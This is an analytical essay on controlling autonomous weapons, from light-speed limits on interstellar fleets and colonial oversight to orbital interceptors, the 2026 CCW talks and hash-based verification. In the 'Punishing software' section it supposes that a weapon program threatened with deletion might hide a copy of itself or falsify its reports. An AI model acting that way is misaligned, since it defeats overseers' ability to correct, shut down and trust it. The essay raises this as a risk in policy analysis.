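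But the bombing of Iraqi villages in the 1920s was a policy, as were the drone attacks in Kherson, and machines would have carried out either as ordered. Soldiers on the spot sometimes stop crimes as well as commit them. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. An occupier that wanted fewer crimes of anger without losing people like Thompson could put remotely controlled machines at its checkpoints, with operators who could still refuse to fire.

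## Can anyone control a war between the stars?

An operator who can refuse to fire protects people at a checkpoint only if she sees them in time and her refusal reaches the weapon before it fires. Neither would be possible across interstellar distances. Nobody has fought an interstellar war or knows how to send an army to another star, so this is a thought experiment within the limits of known physics, including the speed of light.

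### Three distances

Signal delay, *d*, is the time a message takes to travel between a weapon and its supervisor. A supervisor on Earth sees what the weapon saw *d* earlier, and her reply takes another *d* to arrive. If she needs time *t* to decide, she can veto an attack only if the weapon waits at least 2*d* + *t* after selecting a target.

| Force at | One-way delay | Report and reply | Veto from Earth | Recall from Earth | Revised orders |
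|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | Works against slow targets | Works | Work |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | Fails against anything that moves | Works for missions lasting hours | Work |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.24 years | 8.5 years | Fails | Fails once the force has arrived | Arrive years too late |

If the supervisor on Earth needs ten seconds to think, a weapon on the Moon has to wait about 13 seconds for her veto. That delay is acceptable if the target is a parked vehicle but too long if it is an incoming missile. A weapon on Mars would have to wait between 6 and 44 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, and a target that can drive would be gone. Recall still works on Mars, because a drone with three hours left to fly can turn back when the order arrives after 22 minutes.

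A fleet sent to attack Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, would take about 42 years to get there at a tenth of the speed of light, which is far faster than any spacecraft yet built. Earth could call off the attack only in the first 38 years, because a later order would reach the fleet after it had arrived. Many of the people entitled to call off the attack would be the children and grandchildren of those who launched it.

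Once the fleet is fighting, Earth can only revise its orders, and a twenty-year war leaves time for just two rounds of report and reply.

### A ceasefire at Proxima Centauri

Suppose two governments on Earth have forces fighting each other at Proxima Centauri. They sign a peace on 1 January 2400 and immediately order both forces to stop. The order arrives in late March 2404. If the forces obey at once, the news reaches Earth in June 2408, about 8.5 years after the signing.

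A force that attacks once a week would carry out about 220 attacks after its government had made peace. These attacks would serve no purpose, because the war would already be over. Yet all of them might be lawful, because the commanders could not have known about the peace. If one force ignored the order to stop, Earth would find out in June 2408, and a second order would arrive in September 2412. Negotiating peace with a government at Proxima Centauri would be even slower, because ten rounds of offer and reply would take 85 years.

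Diplomats dealt with a smaller version of this problem in 1814. American and British negotiators signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December, but the news had not crossed the Atlantic by 8 January 1815, when the two armies fought the Battle of New Orleans and about 300 men died. The generals broke no rule, because the text reproduced in the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* required fighting to stop only after both sides had ratified the treaty, which they did in February.

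The negotiators also planned for slow news at sea. Each side had to return any ship it captured after a grace period, which began at ratification and lasted 12 days off most of the American coast, 60 days in the Atlantic as far south as the Cape of Good Hope, and 120 days in the most distant seas. A treaty for Proxima Centauri could likewise set a ceasefire date there a little over four years after the signing.

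Such a schedule can provide for the return of ships, but it cannot undo deaths. On 30 June 1815, after the longest limit had expired, the American warship *Peacock* met a British East India Company vessel near Java. The British captain said the war was over, but the American captain suspected a trick and opened fire, killing several people. He released the vessel soon afterwards.

An order to stop a distant machine would raise the same doubt, because the enemy might have forged it. Confirming the order with Earth would take 8.5 years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out that interstellar communication rules out protocols that need many rounds of feedback. Each order would therefore have to include proof that it was genuine, such as a code that the fleet could check with a key brought from Earth. If the enemy became able to produce such codes, a warning from Earth would take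 more than four years to reach the fleet.

### Four ways to limit the fleet

Under expiring authority, the weapons may attack only until a certain date. If Earth extended that date by sending regular renewals, the expiry would do little to help a ceasefire, because renewals already on their way would keep arriving for 4.24 years after the peace. It would help mainly if the order to stop got lost or if no government survived to send one. A fixed date, such as two years after arrival, would end the fighting without any message, but the enemy could wait for it to pass, and the fleet might lose its authority in the middle of a battle.

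Narrow standing orders would reduce the harm done before the ceasefire arrived. If the machines could fire only at ships and missiles attacking them, and never at settlements, most of the 220 attacks would not happen. But the fleet could not conquer anything. It would also depend on target profiles written more than 40 years earlier, and a civilian transport designed since then might look like a warship.

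Human commanders aboard the ships could accept a surrender, arrange a local truce or notice that a target had become a refugee camp. They would have to survive the voyage, though, and anyone born on the way would never have seen Earth. Such a crew might make its own peace, or start a war that Earth did not want.

Orders from Earth would always be out of date, which undermines what seems the safest remedy, a ban on attacking without fresh orders. Earth would decide using a report that was 4.24 years old, and its approval would take another 4.24 years to reach the fleet. By then, the information behind the order would be about 8.5 years old. The ban would spare people mainly by making attacks pointless, and a fleet that obeyed it strictly could not defend itself.

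The most defensible rules let machines shoot only at what is attacking them, and only until a fixed date, and leave every other attack to people on the spot. A fleet under those rules would be little use for conquest. A government that wanted its fleet to do more would have to accept that it could not control the war it was starting.

### Governors overseas

Empires before the telegraph also had to control people who could not wait for instructions. These empires are the best historical evidence available, but the future need not follow them. *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?* (2025), which considers how settlers might gain independence, warns against assuming that it will. The empires' delays were also much shorter than those between stars. A letter from Spain usually took a few months to reach Mexico, and one from London took about six months to reach Bengal.

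Spain reviewed many of its officials when they left office, in a procedure called the *residencia*. A judge invited people to bring complaints, the official had to answer them, and the judge could impose a fine or a ban from office. Colonial officials had their hearings in the colony, so witnesses did not have to cross an ocean. But judges could be bribed, and the judge was sometimes the official's successor. The review of Hernán Cortés, who had conquered Mexico largely on his own initiative, began in 1526 and never reached a final verdict.

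Spanish officials could also suspend a royal order that did not suit local conditions and ask the king to reconsider, using the formula "I obey but do not carry out". Similar discretion could be useful in a machine if it applied only to orders to attack, for example when the target had since become a hospital. A machine that suspended an order to stop because it thought Earth was misinformed would be out of control.

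In 1787 the House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, who had led the British administration in Bengal from 1772 to 1785, on charges that included extorting money from Indian rulers. His trial before the House of Lords began in 1788 and ended with his acquittal in 1795. The trial was a warning to later governors that Parliament might examine their conduct, but it came too late to protect anyone from what Hastings had done.

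Both procedures relied on officials having something to lose, such as a career, property or a good name at home. A commander at Proxima Centauri who never expected to see Earth again would have much less to fear. Spain's high courts in the colonies, which could check a viceroy while he was in office, are a better model. A fleet could carry judges whom the commander could not dismiss and who reported to Earth separately. They would need the power to stop an attack, because a report could only lead to punishment years later.

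### Punishing software

Later punishment can deter others, keep an offender from doing more harm and show victims that someone has answered for a crime. All three are harder to achieve if the commander is a program.

Suppose a program kills 10,000 civilians at Proxima Centauri after receiving the ceasefire order. Earth learns of this 4.24 years later and sentences the program to deletion, but the sentence takes another 4.24 years to arrive. By then there may be 40 copies of the program, some made before the killings and others retrained since. A copy made before the killings did nothing wrong, but might also kill civilians in the same situation. A retrained copy may remember the killings but no longer be disposed to repeat them. Punishing either seems pointless or unfair, so Earth would do better to replace every copy that would kill civilians in that situation, as an army withdraws faulty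 software.

The threat of deletion would deter a program only if it wanted to survive, and such a program would have a reason to hide a copy of itself or falsify its reports. The threat could therefore make it less obedient. Someone would also have to carry out the deletion, and if the only machines there ran the same program, Earth would have to rely on the offender to do it.

Because a program can be copied, it can be tested in ways that a human governor cannot. Before launch, engineers could run it through thousands of simulated ceasefires, forged messages and surrenders. Earth could also keep an identical copy and test it on each new situation that the fleet reported. The test would be informative only if the distant program had not learned anything in the meantime, which is another reason to forbid learning after launch. Even then, a bad result would come 4.24 years after the fleet had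 acted.

### Would distant settlements go to war?

This matters because distant settlements might have reasons to fight. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space endangers humanity. The Space Review describes him as putting space settlement in the same category as nuclear war. Crawford replies in *Brightening the Skies* that the risks of interplanetary war and totalitarian government deserve serious attention, but people may be able to reduce them.

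In Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlers around other stars would evolve and alter themselves until they were separate species who could hardly understand one another. Each would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see its weapons as a threat. On Earth a government can break this spiral by enforcing peace, but a signal to the star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because a victim might not know which of many neighbours had attacked it.

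Distance can also make peace more likely. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) argues that people fight over resources they both want, while isolated settlements would share almost nothing. It also objects to treating a war as a serious danger merely because nobody can rule it out. These are good replies to a prediction of constant war, but weaker against a war that begins in fear, since a settlement could fear a neighbour whose resources it did not want.

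In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, rejects most of Torres's case. He argues that human aggression is a product of natural selection, and that beings who design their own successors could leave it behind. He also thinks plunder would be pointless, because defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted and billions of other stars would be undefended. Torres's talk of weapons that destroy galaxies could mean scattering the stars of the Milky Way, which would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. Ćirković accepts that a fanatical movement might still fight, but expects it would find broadcasting its ideas easier.

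He is less convincing about control. He compares communication delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, but imperial messengers usually needed weeks or months. Even those shorter delays let governors start wars without permission.

The researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar conclusion in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), though he warned that he is not a physicist. He imagined two equally advanced civilisations, each using the energy of a whole galaxy, and concluded that an attacker would use far more resources than a prepared defender. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he explains that an invasion fleet must carry fuel to slow down when it arrives, and that its exhaust points at the defenders as it brakes, which reveals the fleet.

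A ship that must stop at its destination needs far more fuel than a missile that doesn't. A rocket's starting mass grows exponentially with its total change in speed, so also stopping squares the ratio of starting mass to final mass. If a missile needs 7 tonnes at launch for every tonne it delivers, a ship that must stop with its own fuel needs 49.

Conquest is therefore much harder than destruction. An object that does not slow down needs no warhead, because at a tenth of the speed of light one tonne carries about as much energy as 100 million tonnes of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A defender with enough warning might deflect it, but a city cannot be moved out of the way, and an attacker can calculate decades ahead where its planet will be. Millidge's own exceptions include attackers who hate their enemy enough to strike regardless of what they would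 lose, and young civilisations that a first strike could destroy with few resources. Any settlement that humans could found in the next few centuries would be in the second group.

Outdated information about a possible enemy could make a first strike more tempting. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers travellers moving so close to the speed of light that 10,000 years of human history would pass in less than a year of their own time. From their point of view, a harmless people could become dangerous very quickly, which would give them a motive to hide or to send machines to destroy possible enemies first. Settlers at Proxima Centauri would face a much milder version of the problem, since their news from Earth would be 4.24 years old.

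The risk also grows with the number of settlements. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that one of them would eventually release something unstoppable, such as machines that copy themselves and hunt for civilisations. If each of 1,000 settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each century, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent after 1,000 centuries. However, this result depends on the chance assigned to each settlement, which nobody can estimate, and assumes that the settlements never learn to prevent or defeat such machines.

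Frequent wars of conquest seem unlikely, because they would take too many resources for too little gain. A rare war of destruction is more plausible, and autonomous weapons would make it worse. Self-copying machines would be the most reckless weapons to use, since they could outlast the quarrel and the government that sent them.

Two works of fiction illustrate these fears, though neither is evidence. In Joe Haldeman's novel *The Forever War* (1974), soldiers travel so fast that centuries pass on Earth during their few years of service. The hero returns from his last battle to learn that the war had ended more than two centuries earlier and had begun with a misunderstanding. In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, a long-dead species built self-copying machines to win a war. The machines destroyed their makers along with the enemy, and they still kill any living thing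 they find.

### Weapons in Earth orbit

Machines already make fast decisions in space near Earth. Signals between the ground and a satellite in low orbit take a small fraction of a second, so the main difficulty there is the speed of the weapons. According to *The Geopolitical Economy of Space Resources* (Rowan, 2025), Israel's Arrow defence system intercepted a Houthi ballistic missile about 150 kilometres above the Earth on 31 October 2023. If an interceptor and a missile approach each other at 5 kilometres a second, the distance between them shrinks by 50 kilometres while a supervisor takes ten seconds to decide. People can decide whether to launch the interceptor, but software has to steer the last part of its flight.

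Interceptors in orbit would leave even less time. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include them. The aim is to hit a missile before its engines burn out, which happens only three to five minutes after launch for a long-range missile. The system would have to detect the launch, identify it and fire within perhaps a minute or two, so its designers will want to let it fire by itself.

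Letting an interceptor fire automatically at rising missiles would be riskier than putting a ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode, because a rocket carrying astronauts also rises on a bright plume. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, although Norway had announced the launch. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and the Russians had a few minutes to see that the rocket was flying away from them. An automatic interceptor might have fired before then. Advance notice of launches would help if the software used it, and so would a rule against automatic firing in peacetime.

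Attackers may also have the advantage in orbit, though not between galaxies. Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025) argues that space conflict favours the side that seizes the initiative, and that defence should consist of immediate, coordinated counterattacks. Kleitz accepts that this could increase the incentive to strike first, and suggests deterrence and arms control as remedies. If machines carried out the counterattacks, a collision with debris might trigger them before anyone had established its cause. The experts in Via Satellite's *Space Defense in 2040* (2026) expect autonomous systems and AI targeting to transform warfare in orbit. Deudney, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point for Space*, compares orbit to "the utility room of our crowded planetary apartment building". War there would also harm civilians, who depend on satellites for navigation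 and communications.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not prohibit most of these weapons. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional ones, whether people or software control them. It also forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

The treaty is stronger on responsibility. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. A government would still be responsible for an armed satellite if a contractor operated it or its software selected the target. The Liability Convention of 1972 also requires states to compensate for damage on the ground without proof of fault, much as Crootof proposes for war torts. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978,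 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

However, a claimant must prove fault when the damage is to another country's satellite. If an autonomous interceptor destroyed a weather satellite by mistake, the satellite's owner might have to show that someone had tested or used the interceptor carelessly. Lawyers also disagree about how far the convention applies in war.

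Nothing in the Outer Space Treaty limits it to the solar system. A state whose contractor sent an armed ship to Proxima Centauri would be responsible for what the ship did there, but could not give it the continuing supervision that Article VI requires.

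## Can states agree on rules that hold?

The Outer Space Treaty requires states to supervise what their companies do in orbit, but no treaty yet sets specific rules for autonomous weapons. By the end of 2026 states had agreed on a list of principles and two more years of work, but not on whether the result would be binding. Even binding rules would have to be kept in wars where each side suspects the other of cheating and neither can easily check.

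### From briefings to a draft

The CCW seemed suited to the issue because its parties had banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them. The parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, and at first few delegates knew the subject. International Institute for Peace's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* describes Russell patiently explaining autonomy to them, and a briefer from the AI company DeepMind becoming disillusioned after getting only 30 minutes to speak. The parties set up the formal expert group in 2016, and it started work the next year, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government page.

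In November 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which *Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* lists among the main steps in the talks. The principles affirm that IHL applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but they create no new obligations. At a review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and the conference sent the issue back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes.

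Two years later the parties gave the experts the more definite task of agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct, so governments that disagreed about which to adopt could still work on the same text. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, merged the states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments.

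In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details*, 2025). That number had grown to more than 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) and to 76 by early September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

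### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by voting, so supporters of new rules have done better there. On 2 December 2024 it ordered informal talks in New York in 2025 (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The resolution passed with 166 votes in favour and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. States that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva still limited the talks to two days, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*.

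In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The ICRC says 163 states supported it, as Anews reported. The other 30 of the UN's 193 members voted against, abstained or did not vote.

The figure of 163 overstates the support for a binding treaty. At the CCW conference a month later, Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 countries in favour of one, Anews reported. The number is lower partly because dozens of UN members have not joined the CCW. A government can also vote for "an instrument" in the General Assembly without promising to accept a treaty, and such resolutions do not bind even the states that vote for them.

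### One objection is enough

Under the CCW's consensus rule, the parties don't vote. They adopt a text only if none of them objects, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* calls an effective veto for every state. Even if each of the 128 parties had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28 per cent. Real governments do not decide independently, but the calculation shows why drafters remove anything that a single delegation might refuse.

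A state can use its veto to stop other states from adopting a new CCW protocol, even though the protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. Russia could let others adopt a protocol and stay out, but it has reasons to block one, since a treaty that most countries had joined could make its weapons harder to export and its attacks easier to condemn.

*Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) finds that two patterns have together hindered compromise in the talks on autonomous weapons, where states decide by consensus and are supposed to trade concessions until they meet somewhere in the middle. Several great powers consistently opposed new regulation, while weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence. These findings come from a new dataset on the talks and an analysis of texts. A plausible explanation is that a coalition of dozens of states cannot easily give up part of a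 position it has just agreed on, while a great power that prefers no new rules gets what it wants by waiting.

The rule has one advantage for those who want limits. Netherlands and You notes that all the major military powers are parties to the CCW, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. If these powers accept a sentence about human control, critics can later quote it to them.

### The report of 4 September

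The experts' final session nearly ran out of time. On the evening of Friday 4 September, in den Bosch told delegations to "stop the clock", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. This diplomatic custom lets a meeting keep its official date when it runs past midnight, which probably explains why Human Rights Watch says the session ended in the early hours of 5 September.

In den Bosch summarised the adopted report for the parties the following week, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed. After its working definition of the weapons, it covers four subjects:

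- **Prohibitions.** IHL applies to autonomous weapons, together with its existing prohibitions and restrictions. Human Rights Watch says the text restricts systems that cannot comply with that law. It does not add the ban on targeting people that campaigners and the ICRC want.
- **Human judgement and control.** People must exercise judgement and control so that attacks comply with the law, and the report specifies how they can do so.
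- **Life-cycle duties.** States should reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, and it must be possible to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.
- **Accountability.** The report includes measures to keep people responsible for what the weapons do.

The section on control leaves room for a good deal of autonomy. Türkiye stated for the record that one of its paragraphs does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, a drone could shoot at whatever attacked it without further human approval if its commander had authorised self-defence before launch. Two fleets with such permission could start the kind of exchange Scharre worries about.

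### What disappeared

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 was more demanding than the report in most respects. The biggest omission from the report was a paragraph under which states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. States could keep only the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures.

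In den Bosch removed this paragraph on 3 September and explained why in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" would have been worse than no paragraph because it might suggest that existing obligations were optional. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia said the text ought to have covered transfers and weapons ending up in the wrong hands. Without the paragraph, the text covers governments that sell unlawful weapons much less than governments that use them.

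| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" from it | Chair deleted the paragraph |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions into account | References removed |
| Relevant law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
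| Targets | Use restricted to military objects | Restriction gone by July |
| Weapon's expected effects | States ensure that people understand them | States ensure that people can understand them |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", within their own obligations |

Human Rights Watch reported the removal of ethics and of design and development, and the narrower choice of law. In den Bosch's own summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader than international humanitarian law. The difference could matter in an occupied town, where human rights law may also apply.

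The change about understanding matters because an army could meet the new wording by producing a clear manual that none of its operators had read. The chair said he made the change because understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but an army can at least test whether its operators understand a weapon before sending them to war.

The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became stronger. The December draft said only that states "should" conduct them, while the text hours before adoption said "must". Türkiye's reservations about the "must" clauses reduce the effect of this change.

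Some of the most useful wording was added and then dropped within a few months. In a statement dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to keep provisions to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December draft had not used these words, but the July draft required "adequately predictable and reliable" targeting functions. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report contains none of the four terms. Testers could have turned predictability and reliability into figures, such as a maximum number of wrong targets per thousand.

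Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria was more cautious, telling the parties that "a few delegations" had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The timing supports the complaint. On 3 September Switzerland called that day's text a minimum basis for going forward and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Delegations then weakened the text further, and Switzerland did not block the result.

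According to a post at the Lieber Institute, the report does little more than repeat existing IHL. That is a fair description of its prohibitions but a little harsh on the rest. The parties had never before agreed on such a detailed description of the weapons, and governments that oppose a treaty have now accepted that complying with the law takes human judgement and control.

### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

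The report recommended to the Review Conference in November that the parties endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group would continue.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, had also named India as a main opponent, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

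Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and the parties never reviewed the convention, which was the purpose of their meeting. Delegates argued overnight about a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

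The main wording dropped was "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to it, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, a Yeni Şafak article that relied on a Swiss broadcaster, uses "develop", probably a translation of the French *élaborer*.

The kind of document a mandate names matters more than the verb it uses. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the resulting binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention, whereas the CCW's names only an instrument. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a new protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was therefore right that the path to binding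 rules is "still open". But any party can block that path in 2028, because both the recommendation and its adoption will require consensus.

### What an inspector can see

Arms-control inspectors can count missile silos in satellite pictures and measure a tank, but autonomy is much harder to find. A quadcopter with a camera, a radio and a small computer can send video to a pilot, follow a target the pilot has marked, or search for people by itself. The only difference may be the software, which a technician can load before a mission and delete before an inspection.

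Inspectors could ask to read a drone's software, but governments will resist. Türkiye stated on 4 September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, and an enemy who obtained either could learn how to deceive the weapon. Inspectors would also learn only what software was on that drone on that day. A ban on putting powerful computers in drones would be easier to check, but it would also rule out navigation without satellites and the target lock that lets a drone continue attacking a marked target under jamming.

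It is therefore easier to prove a violation than compliance. A captured drone with no antenna and a list of targets in its memory is strong evidence against the army that launched it, as the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia showed. But inspecting a thousand drones and finding no such list proves very little about the next thousand. The Zaporizhzhia code was also readable because nobody had encrypted it, and armies can avoid that mistake in future.

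Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, suggested in 2013 that armies could themselves prove that humans controlled their weapons. For each attack, the army would record what the operator saw and did. It would keep the recording secret but send an international body a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one pixel of the recording would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If someone later questioned the attack, the army would release that recording, and investigators would recalculate the hash. A match would prove that the army had not altered the recording since sending the hash.

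The scheme protects military secrets until there is a reason to reveal one. It also works under jamming, since the operator's command originates at the control station and the record stays there even if the munition is destroyed. To find missing records, investigators would have to identify strike sites from craters and witness accounts, because an army that made an illegal attack would leave it off its own list. If 2 per cent of the army's strikes had no valid record, investigators who requested the records for 150 randomly chosen sites would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

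A hash cannot show that a recording was honest to begin with. An army could film a soldier pressing a button that was connected to nothing, although staging thousands of these films would involve many potential witnesses. Even an honest recording shows only that someone approved the attack, not that the approval was a real check, so a war full of 20-second approvals would pass inspection.

A two-tier treaty would allow some autonomous attacks on vehicles. In these attacks, the operator would order a launch rather than a specific strike. The army would then have to record the search area, time limit, target categories and software version. Investigators could compare this record with the place and time of a strike. If a munition with a recorded 30-minute limit hit a truck four hours after launch, they would know that either the record was false or the limit had failed.

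Public declarations would help in a similar way. A state could declare which autonomous weapons it has, what they may target and when it last reviewed them. It could lie, but one captured drone could expose the lie, so officials may prefer not to. These measures would mainly help investigators after an attack. They would not reassure a government that fears an enemy will make all its drones autonomous on the first night of a surprise attack.

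### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have kept to some weapons bans without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, has no inspection system, but no army has openly equipped its troops with such weapons since.

That ban was unusually easy to keep. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies kept the rangefinders and target markers that can blind someone by accident. An army that gave up blinding lasers could still use rifles and artillery against the same soldiers. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to keep, because many governments think they will need these weapons to cope with jamming and large attacks, and because the experts' definition, which is based on capability and not design, covers weapons that armies already own and value.

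Anti-personnel mines are the better comparison, because armies were using them by the million. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty banning them. They negotiated it outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India did not sign.

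The treaty still had large effects. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and trade in them almost stopped. Some states that hadn't joined also held back, and American forces hardly used anti-personnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991. Compliance was fairly easy to judge, because a mine stays in the ground until someone steps on it or digs it up, and its model often shows where it came from. Compliance with limits on autonomy would be harder to judge, because autonomy would leave much less evidence.

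The war in Ukraine then showed where the ban was weak. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. Ukraine could not do the same, because the treaty binds a state until the end of any armed conflict it is fighting. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. The United States had agreed in November 2024 to send Ukraine mines.

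About 160 states remain in the treaty, so it has not collapsed, but the withdrawals suggest that a country will find it hard to give up a weapon when a hostile neighbour keeps it. Autonomous weapons will probably be even harder to give up, because governments expect them to become more important, whereas most armies in the 1990s thought they could manage without mines. A clause that keeps members bound during a war is sensible, but Ukraine's case shows that a government in danger may look for a way around it.

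### Inside the convention or outside it

Supporters of binding rules can keep working in the CCW or start elsewhere. Campaigners suggested after the 2021 conference that willing states should make their own agreement and then put pressure on the rest, an approach that had largely worked for mines. Those states could do this through a separate conference or through the General Assembly, where the support of 163 states would be more than enough to open negotiations. Russia told the parties in September that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, but it has an obvious interest in saying so because it would have no veto there.

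The UN General Assembly can start negotiations on a weapons treaty, but the states that have the weapons may not join. In July 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after negotiations that the Assembly had started. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty has not removed any warheads from their arsenals, though supporters believe it strengthens the stigma against the weapons.

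A treaty without the main military powers would be clearer and stricter than one that included them, and it could ban weapons that target people. Members could refuse to make such weapons, sell parts for them or let allies use them from their territory. The treaty's effect would depend on who joined. Suppose its members owned a tenth of the world's autonomous weapons, and each country's share of unlawful attacks matched its share of the weapons. If the treaty prevented 80 per cent of its members' unlawful attacks, it would prevent 8 per cent of the world total. A weaker treaty that covered every country would do better if it prevented more than 8 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the states most likely to join a strict treaty seem to be those that would have used the weapons least.

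The weaker text is better only if it changes what the powers do. The mine rules of 1996 are not encouraging. They regulate anti-personnel mines but don't ban them, so Russia, though a party to the rules, has still laid these mines along much of the front in Ukraine. A document that tells armies to obey IHL but lets each decide how would probably restrain them even less.

States can also agree on measures short of a treaty. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) lists political commitments and new governance frameworks alongside binding rules. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, written by a SIPRI researcher and published in Transformer, argues that the choice between a treaty and no treaty is largely a false one. For example, a few drone-producing states could agree to record every autonomous attack or to keep orbital interceptors from firing automatically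 in peacetime. States can break such promises as quickly as they make them, but some of these rules are in each side's own interest, because no government gains from a war that two patrol drones started by mistake.

States can pursue a treaty outside the CCW while continuing to work inside it. The 1996 mine rules and the 1997 ban are both still in force, and each binds some states that the other does not. Supporters could use the next two years to restore what was dropped from the September report, above all the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. They could also draft a stricter treaty now and announce that they will open it for signature if the CCW does not produce a binding protocol in 2028. Russia and the United States might not care, but a government that wants some influence over the rules would have a reason to compromise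 before the deadline.

Waiting until 2028 without such a plan would be a mistake. Austria warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve what the experts had left open, and the new mandate comes close to being one. Each year, armies will also have more autonomous weapons to defend in the negotiations, and manufacturers will have more customers.
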